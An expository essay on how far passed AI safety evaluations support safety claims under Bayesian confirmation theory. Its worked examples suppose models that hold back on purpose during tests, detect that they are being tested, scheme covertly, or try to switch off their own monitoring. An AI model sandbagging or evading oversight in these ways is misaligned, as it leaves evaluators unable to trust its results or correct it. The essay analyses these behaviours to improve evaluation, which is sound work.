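# Whether passed evaluations can confirm safety claims under Bayesian confirmation theory

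## Evaluations, safety claims and degrees of support

AI developers test their models before release and cite the results as evidence that release is acceptably safe. These evaluations are planned tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a model passes one when the result meets a stated safety criterion. According to Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a laboratory usually assembles adversarial prompts, scores the model's responses for harm, compares the scores with fixed thresholds or those of earlier versions, and publishes the outcome in safety reports, press releases and system cards (the technical documents that accompany a new model). Some developers now include these results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety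 cases among the company's new processes, alongside a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

Bayesian confirmation theory, a branch of the philosophy of science, offers a way to work out how strongly a passed evaluation supports a safety claim. It represents degrees of belief as credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that obey the rules of probability, and derives how evidence should change them. For AI developers and their regulators, the question is how much more confident they should be that a model is safe to deploy once it has passed its tests.

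### What a pass is evidence for

Suppose a company plans to let an AI coding agent work on its software for six months, and someone worries that the agent might deliberately sabotage the code. Testers list the skills that serious sabotage would require, build small tasks that need those skills, and run the model on them. The model cannot complete the tasks, which counts as passing the evaluation because the safety criterion is a low score.

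In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call these proxy tasks, and call the reasoning built on them an inability argument. For a low score to support this argument, the testers must have found the routes to harm that matter and chosen tasks that a model would have to be able to do in order to follow those routes. They must also have tried hard to draw out the model's full ability, for instance by training it on human demonstrations of the tasks, and have reason to think such training works. The model must stay incapable for as long as it is in use. The testers must also be roughly as good at thinking up strategies as the users and the model itself. Clymer and colleagues single out this last condition as difficult to justify, since no team will think of everything.

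Inability arguments had been the core of safety cases up to 2024, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which defines "scheming" as an AI covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through one such argument for a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Its central premise is that harmful scheming would take both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of the agent's own situation, so an agent that lacks either is unable to scheme harmfully. The paper expects any future version of the case to drop the inability argument, so the example is simple enough to be useful for theory but out of date for the strongest current models.

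It helps to keep apart four claims that a press release can easily run together:

- E, the pass: the model scored below the threshold on the sabotage tasks.
- T, a safety theory: a claim about the model itself that would explain safe behaviour. Here, the model lacks the ability to carry out serious sabotage.
- O, the observational consequences of T: everything T implies about what anyone could observe, including the model's failure at sabotage tasks that nobody has written.
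- D, the deployment claim: the model will not commit serious sabotage in this company's code during these six months.

Either T or D can be true while the other is false. If a model is able to sabotage the code but never tries, T is false and D is true. T could also hold on the day of the test and D fail in month four, after someone has given the model new tools or further training. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which builds the same kind of argument around thresholds on necessary sub-capabilities, requires a safety case to address such enhancements. T can't be more credible than anything it implies, including O, and the philosopher Clark Glymour used this limit to object to the whole idea of confirming theories.

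A release decision depends on claim D, which developers state with varying precision. Clymer and colleagues want it stated as a probability, with the chance of catastrophe in a given setting and over a given period falling below a threshold such as 0.1%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated it in words. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

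### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem relates the probability of the deployment claim given a pass, $P(D \mid E)$, to the probability of a pass given the deployment claim, $P(E \mid D)$. People often confuse the two. A decision-maker wants the first, but the second is usually easier to estimate.

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E)}$$

$P(D)$ is the prior, the credence in D before the test result, and $P(D \mid E)$ the posterior, the credence after it. The denominator $P(E)$ is the overall probability of a pass, which averages over the possibility that D is true and the possibility that it is false:

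$$P(E) = P(E \mid D)\,P(D) + P(E \mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)$$

For many purposes a second form is handier. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. In odds the theorem becomes a single multiplication:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\neg D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \neg D)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Hawthorne stresses in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that the evidence affects the odds only through the likelihood ratio.

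This split helps people locate their disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that two people with quite different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data if they know, say, how often such data turn up when the hypothesis is true. Their remaining dispute is then about the priors. This works well in medicine because clinics have long records of test results for people who did and did not turn out to be ill. Nobody has such a record for sabotage by AI models, so $P(E \mid \neg D)$, the chance that a model which *would* commit sabotage passes anyway, is itself a judgement, and often a contested one.

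### Two meanings of "confirm"

Philosophers and people who write about AI safety use "confirm" for two different relations. Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, calls them incremental and absolute confirmation. Evidence confirms a claim incrementally when it raises the claim's probability. It confirms the claim absolutely when the claim's probability given the evidence is above some threshold of at least one half. Rudolf Carnap drew the same distinction decades earlier, between "firmness" and increase in firmness. Maher finds that Carl Hempel, a founder of the subject, switched between the two in a single set of principles.

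Evidence can confirm a hypothesis incrementally, by raising its probability, and still leave it extremely improbable. Maher's example is the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads on all of 1,000 tosses. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the hypothesis doubles but remains tiny.

Good evidence for a claim can still leave the claim improbable. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, gives a medical example based on the results of 1,682,504 mammograms. Results were abnormal in about 87% of the screenings where cancer was present and 11% of those where it was not, a likelihood ratio of nearly 8. Yet cancer was present in only 0.6% of all screenings and 4.4% of those with abnormal results. An abnormal scan is therefore good evidence of cancer in the incremental sense, because it raises the probability of cancer, but the patient probably does not have it.

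A claim can also remain very probable after a test that counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives the example of a patient who tests positive for a rare disease. The result lowers the probability that the patient does not have the disease, but that probability can still be very high. High credence in a claim after a test therefore does not show that the test supported the claim.

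The sentence "our evaluations confirm that the model is safe" could mean that the evaluations slightly raised the credence that the model is safe, that this credence is now high, or (as a reader will probably assume) that it is high because of the evaluations. Maher thinks that neither of the first two senses, the technical ones, matches the everyday word. Eagle treats the first, incremental sense as central to Bayesian confirmation theory, and from here on "confirm" means to raise the credence of a claim by any amount.

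### Why a true prediction confirms

Confirmation is easiest to prove when a claim logically guarantees an observation. Suppose T, with the test conditions fixed, entails the pass. Then $P(E \mid T) = 1$, and Bayes' theorem shrinks to

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(T)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing by a number smaller than 1 makes the result larger, so the pass raises the credence in T whenever $P(T)$ was above 0 and $P(E)$ was below 1, that is, whenever nobody had already ruled out the theory or been certain of the result. Before the test, possibilities where the model fails the evaluation had some probability, and T is false in all of them. The pass rules them out without ruling out any possibility where T is true, so T's share of the remaining probability goes up.

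How much a pass raises the credence in T depends on how surprising the pass was. With a prior of 0.5 for T, a pass that had a probability of 0.95 raises the credence to about 0.53, while a pass that had a probability of 0.6 raises it to about 0.83. Eagle gives a historical example of strong support, taken from the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach. Charles Babbage examined printed tables of logarithms, found the same six errors in all but two of them, and concluded that the tables with these errors came from a common source. Shared errors are certain if the tables were copied but extremely improbable if they were calculated independently, so each further shared error pushes the credence in copying closer to 1. By contrast, a model's inability to do something that hardly any model can do is unsurprising and provides little support.

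On the Bayesian account, a result that was certain beforehand confirms nothing. But scientists do argue from facts they have known for years, an objection Glymour raised as the problem of old evidence. Eagle responds by measuring support against background knowledge that leaves out the known result. The choice of background therefore matters when a developer designs a safety argument after seeing the scores.

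### Most safety claims only make a pass likely

Strict entailment is rare in science and even rarer in AI testing. Hawthorne observes that hypotheses usually entail evidence only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as how the instruments work, and that often they merely give the evidence some probability. In the sabotage example, T does not guarantee a pass, because a model might manage each small task but be unable to combine the skills into real sabotage. A task might also leak its own answer, or the scoring script might record a success that never happened. D is even further from guaranteeing a pass, because the able but harmless model makes D true and fails the evaluation.

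*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) treats a model's failure at stealth tasks as evidence that it lacks core subskills of stealth, but not as decisive evidence that it could not scheme covertly in a real deployment.

A pass can still confirm D, because confirmation does not require entailment. A pass confirms D exactly when it is more probable if D is true than if D is false, so that the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. It follows that evidence confirms a claim if and only if its absence would have disconfirmed the claim. If a developer would have treated a failed evaluation as no reason to doubt the deployment claim, because the tasks were unrealistic or the threshold was too cautious, then by the same reasoning the pass is no reason to believe it.

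### A worked example

The following numbers for the coding agent are illustrative but not implausible. Before the evaluation, credence in D is 0.9, based on the model's training, its predecessors and whatever else is known. If D is true, the model passes with probability 0.98. The remaining 0.02 covers cases where a harmless model fails because it is capable of sabotage or because the test is faulty. If D is false, the model still passes with probability 0.7. That may look high for a model that would go on to sabotage the code, but the tasks may miss the route it would take, the elicitation (the effort to draw out its full ability) may have been weak, or the model may have held back on purpose.

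Imagine 1,000 models, each in exactly this position.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D true: no serious sabotage | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| D false: serious sabotage | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |

Of the 952 that pass, 882 are safe, so a pass raises the credence in D from 0.9 to about 0.93. Of the 48 that fail, only 18 are safe, so a failure lowers it to about 0.38. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answers. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.7 = 1.4, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 12.6 to 1. A failure has a ratio of 0.02/0.3 = 1/15, which turns 9 to 1 into 0.6 to 1.

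The failure moves the credence roughly twenty times as far as the pass. This is no quirk of the example or sign of a pessimistic tester. The prior has to equal the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability:

$$0.952 \times 0.926 + 0.048 \times 0.375 \approx 0.9$$

The expected credence after an evaluation must equal the credence before it. Otherwise, one could predict whether the result would raise or lower the credence, and should already have adjusted it. Here a pass was about twenty times as probable as a failure, so a failure must lower the credence about twenty times as much as a pass raises it. A result with a probability of 0.952 can multiply the credence in any claim by at most 1/0.952, or about 1.05, however well the claim predicts the result.

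That explanation also implies that the asymmetry holds only for evaluations the model was expected to pass. Kaur works out cases in which a clean result outweighs a single observed failure, because the harm was common enough for its absence to be surprising.

The pass raises the probability of D from 0.9 to 0.93, so the doubt about D falls from 10% to 7.4%. Removing about a quarter of the doubt is respectable for one test, but the gain is very small against a threshold like the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention. Reaching that threshold from a prior of 0.9 would take a likelihood ratio of 111, and this evaluation's is 1.4. The pass also does little to bring readers with different priors together, since it moves someone who began at 0.8 to 0.85 and someone who began at 0.95 to 0.96.

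In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations. The company attached no numbers to these ratings, but the change is in the direction one would expect from Bayesian updating when a developer starts out confident and then sees something it had thought unlikely.

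Of the three inputs, the one most worth disputing is the 0.7 probability that a model which would commit sabotage passes the evaluation. If better tasks and harder elicitation cut that probability to 0.1, the same pass, with the same prior, would raise the credence in D to about 0.99. If an unsafe model would instead pass 98% of the time, just as a safe one would, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at 0.9.

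## Why a theory can be no more credible than its observable consequences

Many safety arguments argue for the deployment claim through a theory about the model. The developer argues that passing the evaluation supports the theory and that the theory predicts safe behaviour. In the coding-agent example, the theory, T, is that the model cannot carry out serious sabotage, and O is everything observable that T implies.

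Clark Glymour argued that theories seem pointless if credences obey the rules of probability. A theory can never be more credible than its observable consequences, so it is unclear why anyone should believe the theory when they could believe only those consequences.

### Glymour's objection

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, a chapter of his book *Theory and Evidence*, was writing against philosophers who treat scientific reasoning as the updating of personal degrees of belief. The problem of old evidence comes from the same chapter. The objection about observational consequences takes up little more than a page, and it runs roughly like this:

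1. A theory entails its observational consequences.
2. Rational credences obey the axioms of probability, and evidence changes them by Bayes' theorem.
3. So no evidence can make a theory more credible than its observational consequences. Anyone who believes the theory as well takes on a further chance of being wrong, and this is a "gratuitous risk" unless the theory does some work that its consequences cannot do.
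4. The natural answer is that theories explain and their observational consequences do not. An inability to sabotage code would explain why the model fails at task after task, while a list of the failures, however long, explains nothing.
5. The better a theory explains, the more warrant there is for believing it.

If only T explains, and explaining well brings warrant, we would expect T to be more credible than O at least sometimes. That is impossible under the axioms of probability. Glymour concludes that a Bayesian has to deny that explaining well brings warrant, and he counts this against Bayesianism.

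He ends the chapter by granting that none of its arguments is decisive and that the Bayesian scheme gets important things right. But he thinks the scheme has deep problems, both in treating credences as probabilities and in its account of when evidence bears on a theory.

### The proof, and the price of rejecting it

T entails O, so O is true in every possibility where T is true. The possibilities where O is true therefore divide into those where T is true as well and those where T is false. For any evidence E that has some probability of occurring,

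$$P(O \mid E) = P(T \mid E) + P(O \wedge \neg T \mid E)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so

$$P(T \mid E) \le P(O \mid E)$$

The proof assumes nothing about E, so the inequality holds whether E is one pass, a thousand passes, or the discovery that T explains the passes better than any other theory anyone has thought of. The two credences are equal only when the evidence rules out O being true without T. O would be true and T false if the coding agent could sabotage the code but hid the ability on every occasion, and the evidence falls well short of ruling that out.

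The same proof works for any consequence of T, so T is at most as credible as its least credible consequence. Critics of a safety theory therefore need to cast doubt on only one of its consequences. If T implies that the model would still fail with better prompts, and reviewers give that prediction a credence of 0.6, they cannot give T more than 0.6, however well the model did on everything else.

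One could escape the bound by denying that credences must be probabilities, which Glymour was willing to do. The usual argument against this is that someone whose credences violate the bound can end up with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in T and 0.5 in O, and bets accordingly. They buy a ticket for 60 cents that is worth a dollar if T is true, and sell a ticket for 50 cents that is worth a dollar if O is true. If T is true, O is true as well, so the tickets cancel out and they lose 10 cents. If both are false, neither ticket pays and they also lose 10 cents. If O is true and T is false, they owe a dollar on the ticket they sold and lose $1.10 in total.

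Glymour found Dutch book arguments ingenious but inconclusive. A person can avoid a Dutch book by refusing some of the bets, and for many propositions nobody will ever offer an acceptable wager. T may well be one of them, since the model could hide its ability permanently and a bet on T would then never be settled. Refusing to bet is harder in a release decision, because releasing the model and holding it back both stake something on how it will behave.

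### Accepting a theory without believing it

In *Glymour on Evidence and Explanation* (1983), Bas van Fraassen accepts that a theory can be no more credible than its observable consequences, but denies that explaining well gives us more reason to believe a theory. He distinguishes confirmational virtues, which make a theory more likely to be true, from informational virtues, which make it more informative about the world. He counts explanation as an informational virtue and argues from two principles that such virtues give no reason for belief. The first is that a theory that says everything another theory says, and more, is no more likely to be true than the other. The second is that a feature of a theory gives a reason to believe it only by making it more likely to be true.

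One of his examples is a theory on which the temperature of a body always has the same value as the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. Adding the claim that temperature simply is mean kinetic energy explains why the two values always match. But the amended theory contains an extra claim that could be false, so it is less likely to be true than the original.

He makes the same point about unification. In his fictional history, a country's scientists have separate laws for falling bodies, planets, tides, comets and pendulums, each exactly as Newton's theory implies. Someone then proposes Newton's theory, which brings them all under one pattern. But the theory also has implications for the tides on planets with other moons and for the motions in other solar systems, which the separate laws did not cover. Unifying the laws therefore adds new claims, any of which could be false.

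Van Fraassen argues that scientists can still have good reason to accept a theory, because they can accept it without believing that it is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate (roughly, that everything it implies about observable things is true) and committing to use its concepts to guide further research. Explanatory power is a good reason for acceptance in this sense. Choosing which theory to accept is then like any practical decision with conflicting aims, because the desire for information conflicts with the desire for truth.

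A safety team could take this attitude to T. It could plan its next round of tests around the idea that the model lacks the skills for sabotage, while believing only that the idea's predictions are correct. Van Fraassen's position would still require a bold belief, because O includes the model's behaviour on tasks that nobody has written as well as the test results. A developer would also still have to address the question of credence. Accepting a theory as a guide to research may be sensible at a credence of 0.3, but a release decision depends on how probable harm is.

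Glymour argued that a theory could be better supported than its observational consequences. In his account of evidence, which he called bootstrapping, scientists use some hypotheses of a theory, together with the data, to test others. A theory may have a complete set of axioms that have each passed such a test, while the collection of its observational consequences alone has nothing comparable. Van Fraassen admired this account of testing but disagreed with Glymour's use of it. He argues that a theory's success is good evidence that its parts are true, and better evidence the narrower the part. He suggests that Glymour had noticed something real but misdescribed it. We can have less reason to *accept* the consequences alone than the whole theory, because they make a poor theory, but we never have less reason to believe them.

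### Low credence as the price of saying more

Roger Rosenkrantz's reply to Glymour's chapter, *Why Glymour Is a Bayesian* (1983), does not address this passage directly, but it answers a similar complaint from the philosopher Karl Popper, and that answer applies here too. Popper had argued that if scientists wanted high probability, they would propose theories with very little content, since those are the safest. Rosenkrantz replies that Bayesians use probability to compare theories and need not make it the goal of inquiry. He accepts Popper's own description of the goal as theories that come closer and closer to the truth, which are both informative and correct.

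On this view, Glymour is wrong to move from "less credible than O" to "gratuitous". A theory risks being false because it has content. The claim that the model either will or will not sabotage the code carries no such risk, but it is useless because it has no content.

Rosenkrantz also shows that a more specific claim can gain more from evidence than a broader claim it entails. In Ptolemy's astronomy, Venus moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre lies somewhere on the line from the Earth through the Sun and beyond. The Copernican theory puts the centre at the Sun itself, so it entails the Ptolemaic claim. Rosenkrantz divides the possible positions of the centre into three: close to the Sun, with the Sun inside the circle; well beyond the Sun; and well short of it. Telescopes showed that Venus has the phases one would see in the first case. That result had a probability of 1 under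 the Copernican claim and 1/3 under the Ptolemaic claim, with credence spread evenly over the three positions.

The evidence therefore favours the narrower, Copernican claim over the broad one by a factor of three. Suppose someone was certain of the broad claim and gave the Copernican claim a credence of 0.1. After seeing the phases, they should raise that credence to 0.3, while their credence in the broad claim stays at 1. The Copernican claim is still much less credible than the broad claim, which it entails.

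Another reply to the charge of gratuitous risk is that it also applies to O. O goes well beyond the evidence, since it covers every test that nobody has run. By the same proof, O can be no more credible than the part of it that concerns only tests run on weekdays. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point against van Fraassen. It is safer to claim that a theory is right about observable events on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays than to claim that it is right about them all week, but nobody thinks this casts suspicion on the stronger claim. If extra risk were a sufficient reason to drop T, it would also be a sufficient reason to drop O and believe only the test results.

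### Whether explanation is a reason for belief

Many philosophers are unwilling to accept van Fraassen's reply, since people seem to form justified beliefs on explanatory grounds all the time. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, give the example of a pizza that was in the refrigerator last night. The box is now gone, your roommate tends to eat pizza in the morning, and you conclude that your roommate ate it. Adding this belief to your others makes it less likely that all of them are true, because the new belief could be false. McCain and Poston argue that van Fraassen's case against explanation has the same structure as an argument against ever adding an uncertain belief to the ones you have. Someone persuaded by that argument should not even believe that a card drawn at random will be something other than the king of hearts, although the probability of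 that is 51/52.

They illustrate the Bayesian alternative with numbers. Two facts are known, and exactly two theories could explain them. The first theory starts with a credence of 0.3 and gives each fact a probability of 0.9. Its rival starts at 0.7 and gives each fact a probability of only 0.3. The facts are independent of each other under either theory, so Bayes' theorem gives the first theory a posterior of

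$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

The two facts have a credence of 1, so the theory is still less credible than the facts it explains, as it must be. But its credence has risen from 0.3 to 0.79, and it is now more credible than its rival.

Glymour's claim that warrant goes with explanation is ambiguous. A Bayesian can agree that a theory which explains well should become more credible than it was, or more credible than rivals that explain the same facts badly. But a Bayesian has to reject the claim that such a theory should be more credible than its own consequences, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that. The inequality limits a theory's credibility relative to what it entails, not relative to its rivals. McCain and Poston point out that scientific theories often replace earlier ones instead of adding to them.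 Newton's laws, for instance, replaced and generalised Kepler's second law, according to which planets speed up as they near the Sun. Likewise, the account on which the coding agent is unable to sabotage the code competes with the account on which it is able but held back during the tests. Neither entails the other, so evidence can favour either.

The numerical example's weakness is that McCain and Poston stipulate that the better explanation also makes the facts more probable. A sceptic can say that the probabilities provide all the support and that explanation adds none. Roche and Sober made this objection in a 2013 paper, arguing that explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant.

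McCain and Poston's second argument does not rely on explanation raising a probability. They distinguish the balance of the evidence, meaning how probable it makes a claim, from its weight, meaning how much evidence there is. Suppose overwhelming statistics already show that smoking causes cancer, and someone then discovers the mechanism. Credence in the claim may hardly change, because it was already close to 1. But if part of the data later proved to be fabricated, the mechanism would keep the credence high. Similarly, if a developer understood why a model could not carry out sabotage, discovering a bug in the scoring script would reduce their confidence in that claim less. Critics of the distinction reply that some credence must change in such cases, perhaps the credence in a claim about underlying chances. Either way, explanation would give a reason for belief without making any theory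 more probable than its observable consequences.

Glymour's premise also has support from outside the Bayesian camp. Laudan (1997), in *How About Bust?*, complains that Bayesians and their main statistical rivals both treat a theory's explanatory scope as having little or no bearing on how good the theory is. His example is Uranus, which in the 1840s was departing from the orbit that Newtonian mechanics predicted. According to Laudan, a Bayesian who was more confident in Newtonian mechanics than in the assumption that no large mass lay near Uranus could have kept the theory, dropped the assumption and stopped there. Adams and Leverrier instead calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Galle found Neptune.

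Laudan admits in a footnote that a Bayesian can give reasons for continuing the investigation. One obvious reason is that finding a planet in the predicted place is very improbable if the theory is wrong, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning it is strong evidence for the theory. Laudan also supports Glymour only partly. He thinks the number of problems a theory solves matters most, more than whether it is true or probable. Van Fraassen could agree that solving problems is a merit and call it a reason to accept the theory.

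### How much a theory can gain

The inequality limits the total credence in T after the evidence is in, but not how much that credence rises. Van Fraassen draws this distinction in a footnote. He considers it obvious that we must believe a theory's consequences at least as much as the theory, and that new evidence need not affect them as it affects the theory.

People seem prone to confuse credibility with confirmation. In a well-known psychology problem, subjects read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible for the same reason that T cannot be more credible than O. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people who make this mistake are often soundly judging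 how strongly the description confirms each claim. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) explains that classic cases like Linda's satisfy conditions under which the evidence confirms the conjunction more than the conjunct alone. That mathematical point holds whether or not subjects are really tracking confirmation, which psychologists can debate and which the 2012 paper tests in three experiments.

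To see the same thing happen with a safety theory, take the part of O that the evaluation did not test, such as the model's failure at sabotage tasks nobody has written, and call it $O_u$. T entails $O_u$. Let the prior credences be 0.2 for T and 0.5 for $O_u$. If T is true, the model is certain to pass. If T is false, the model passes with a probability of 0.5, whether or not $O_u$ is true. The overall probability of a pass is then

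$$P(E) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

and Bayes' theorem gives the credences after the pass:

| | Before the pass | After the pass |
|---|---|---|
| T true (and so $O_u$ true) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| T false, $O_u$ true | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| $O_u$ false | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| **Total for $O_u$** | **0.50** | **0.58** |

T gains 13 percentage points and $O_u$ gains 8, so the theory has risen further than its consequences and is still well below them.

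In the table's example, the test results are relevant to the untested tasks only for someone who gives T some credence. The pass lowered the credence that $O_u$ is true without T from 0.30 to 0.25, so all of the rise in the credence of $O_u$ came from the rise in the credence of T. Someone who had given T no credence, and had kept 0.5 for $O_u$, would have learned nothing about the untested tasks from the pass, because without T a pass was equally likely whether $O_u$ was true or false. Glymour asks why anyone should entertain a theory when they could have its consequences more safely. Here the reason is that entertaining T, even at a credence of 0.2 and without believing it, lets them learn about the untested tasks from the test results.

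I chose the numbers to make this stand out, so to speak.

With other numbers, the pass would support $O_u$ directly, for example if past models that failed one set of sabotage tasks had usually failed the next, whatever the reason.

The result also depends on leaving the pass itself out of the comparison, because T can gain more than a consequence only if that consequence does not already guarantee the pass. The full set of consequences O includes everything T guarantees, so if T guarantees the pass, O does too. The pass then multiplies both credences by the same factor, and O rises by more because it started higher. According to a formula of Rosenkrantz's, the rise in T equals the rise in O times $P(T \mid O)$. For example, if the pass has a probability of 0.5 when O is false, and T starts at 0.2 and O at 0.5, then T rises to 0.27 and O to 0.67.

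Even if a theory passed every test, it would remain less credible than its observable consequences. Douven, in *Empirical Equivalence, Explanatory Force, and the Inference to the Best Theory*, discusses philosopher Jon Dorling's case of two people who disagree about a theory that posits unobservable things. One gives the theory a credence of 0.6 and the other 0.2, and both give its observable consequences a probability of 0.2 if the theory is false. If they become practically certain of all the consequences, the believer's credence in the theory rises to about 0.9 and the doubter's to about 0.6. Dorling took this to show that evidence alone could convert a doubter.

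Douven objects that a sophisticated doubter like van Fraassen would not start with a credence of 0.2. Van Fraassen represents agnosticism about a theory as a vague credence, ranging from 0 to the credence of the theory's least probable consequence. Evidence can move the top of this range but never the bottom, so the doubter remains agnostic. The inequality Glymour complained about sets the upper end of the range.

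It is hard to keep such agnosticism about a theory from making predictions vague too. In the table's example, an agnostic's credence in T would range from 0 to 0.5. After the pass, it would range from 0 to 0.67, and their credence in $O_u$, which concerns untested behaviour, would change from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.5 to 0.67. The agnostic can prevent this by deciding directly how much the pass should change their credence in $O_u$, but would then need grounds for that decision that do not come from T.

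### What the bound means for safety claims

Release decisions depend on the deployment claim D. If T entails D, the same proof shows that D is at least as credible as T. T's credibility is therefore a lower bound on D's, not an upper bound, and a developer with strong evidence for T can use that lower bound.

Suppose "the model is aligned" implies that it will not deliberately sabotage the code. Then the bound rules out being 95% sure that the model is aligned but only 90% sure that it will not deliberately sabotage the code. A company could, however, coherently doubt that its model is aligned and still be confident that six months will pass without serious sabotage, because the model has little access or because people review everything it writes.

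However, T rarely entails D without further assumptions. If T is that the model is incapable of serious sabotage, the model must remain as incapable as it was when it was tested, and it must be unable to make up for what it lacks with help from a person or another model. "Serious sabotage" must also cover the same acts in T as in D. A theory about aims needs different assumptions. A model with no harmful aims can still wreck a codebase by accident, so such a theory supports D only if D concerns deliberate sabotage and the model's aims stay harmless through six months of use and any attempts to subvert them.

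Put all the extra assumptions together and call them A. What entails D is then T and A jointly, and the floor under D is lower:

$$P(D) \ge P(T \wedge A) \ge P(T) + P(A) - 1$$

With a credence of 0.95 in T and 0.9 in A, the guaranteed minimum for D is 0.85. A 0.1% limit on the chance of harm would require a credence of 99.9% in D, and this route alone guarantees that only if the doubts about T and A add up to no more than 0.1%. D may be more credible than this minimum, since the model could behave well for reasons unrelated to T. But a pass that raises the credence in T does not always raise the credence in D, even when T alone entails D.

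## Whether support from a pass reaches untested cases

Carl Hempel held that, on any adequate account of confirmation, evidence that confirms a theory must also confirm everything the theory entails. This requirement, called the special consequence condition, seems obvious. Safety arguments rely on it when they use test results to support a theory about the model, and then use the theory to support claims about untested cases.

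Bayesian confirmation violates the condition. Suppose someone draws a card from a standard pack and learns that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king). Credence that it is a red jack rises from 2/52 to 2/12 (about 4% to 17%). "Red jack" entails "red", but credence that the card is red stays at one half, because half of the pack and half of the face cards are red. Credence that it is a red jack rises by about 13 percentage points, and credence that it is any other red card falls by the same amount.

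The condition does hold for absolute confirmation. A consequence is always at least as probable as the theory, so if the evidence leaves the theory above the threshold, the consequence is above it too. Yablo and Fitelson, in *When Confirmation Transmits*, credit Carnap with showing that the condition holds for this sense of "confirm" but not the other. Someone who confuses the two senses could easily assume it holds for both.

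Evidence for a theory can even count against one of its consequences. In *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Earman and Salmon give Carnap's example of a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win. The five women are two local juniors and three seniors from out of town. The five men are one local junior, two local seniors and two juniors from out of town. News that a woman has won raises the probability that the winner is from out of town from 1/2 to 3/5, and does the same for the probability that the winner is a senior. Each of these hypotheses implies that the winner is either from out of town or a senior, but the news lowers the probability of that from 7/10 to 3/5. It falls because the news rules out the four men who fit exactly one of the two descriptions.

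### How a pass can lower confidence in safety

Suppose testers give an agent opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to switch off its own monitoring, and it passes if they never catch it trying. Here, an aligned model is one with no harmful aims, and "severe harm" means only deliberate severe harm, so an aligned model would cause none. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before the pass | Probability of a pass | After the pass |
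|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Not aligned, but incapable of severe harm | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Capable and harmful | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| **No severe harm (aligned or incapable)** | **0.60** | **0.5** | **0.45** |

The pass raises the credence that the model is aligned from 0.10 to 0.15. "Aligned" entails "no severe harm", but the credence in "no severe harm" falls from 0.60 to 0.45. If a developer reported only the gain for alignment, the report would be true but would omit the higher probability of severe harm, which should make everyone more worried.

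This happens because a misaligned model with little ability tries something crude and fails the test more often than not, whereas a capable one usually passes, perhaps because it detects that it is being tested. Most of the credence in "no severe harm" came from the possibility that the model was incapable, and the pass is strong evidence against that.

The result depends on all three kinds of input. With the other numbers unchanged, the pass would raise the credence in "no severe harm" if an incapable model's probability of passing were above 0.88, if a capable and harmful model's were below 0.5, or if the prior credence in "aligned" were above 0.5, with the total for "no severe harm" still at 0.6. Passing an ability test like the one for the coding agent would usually raise the credence in "no severe harm", since incapable models nearly always pass such a test.

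In general, if T entails D, then D can be true either along with T or without it, and the change in its credence is the sum of the changes in those two parts:

$$\Delta P(D) = \Delta P(T) + \Delta P(D \wedge \neg T)$$

Support for T reaches D exactly when T gains more probability than "D without T" loses. In the table, T gains 0.05 and "D without T" loses 0.20, so the support does not reach D. Yablo and Fitelson prove an equivalent condition: the evidence must raise the probability of T by more than it raises the probability that either T is true or D is false. Here, the second claim is that the model is either aligned or dangerous. The pass raises the probability of that claim by 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70, but raises the probability that the model is aligned by only 0.05.

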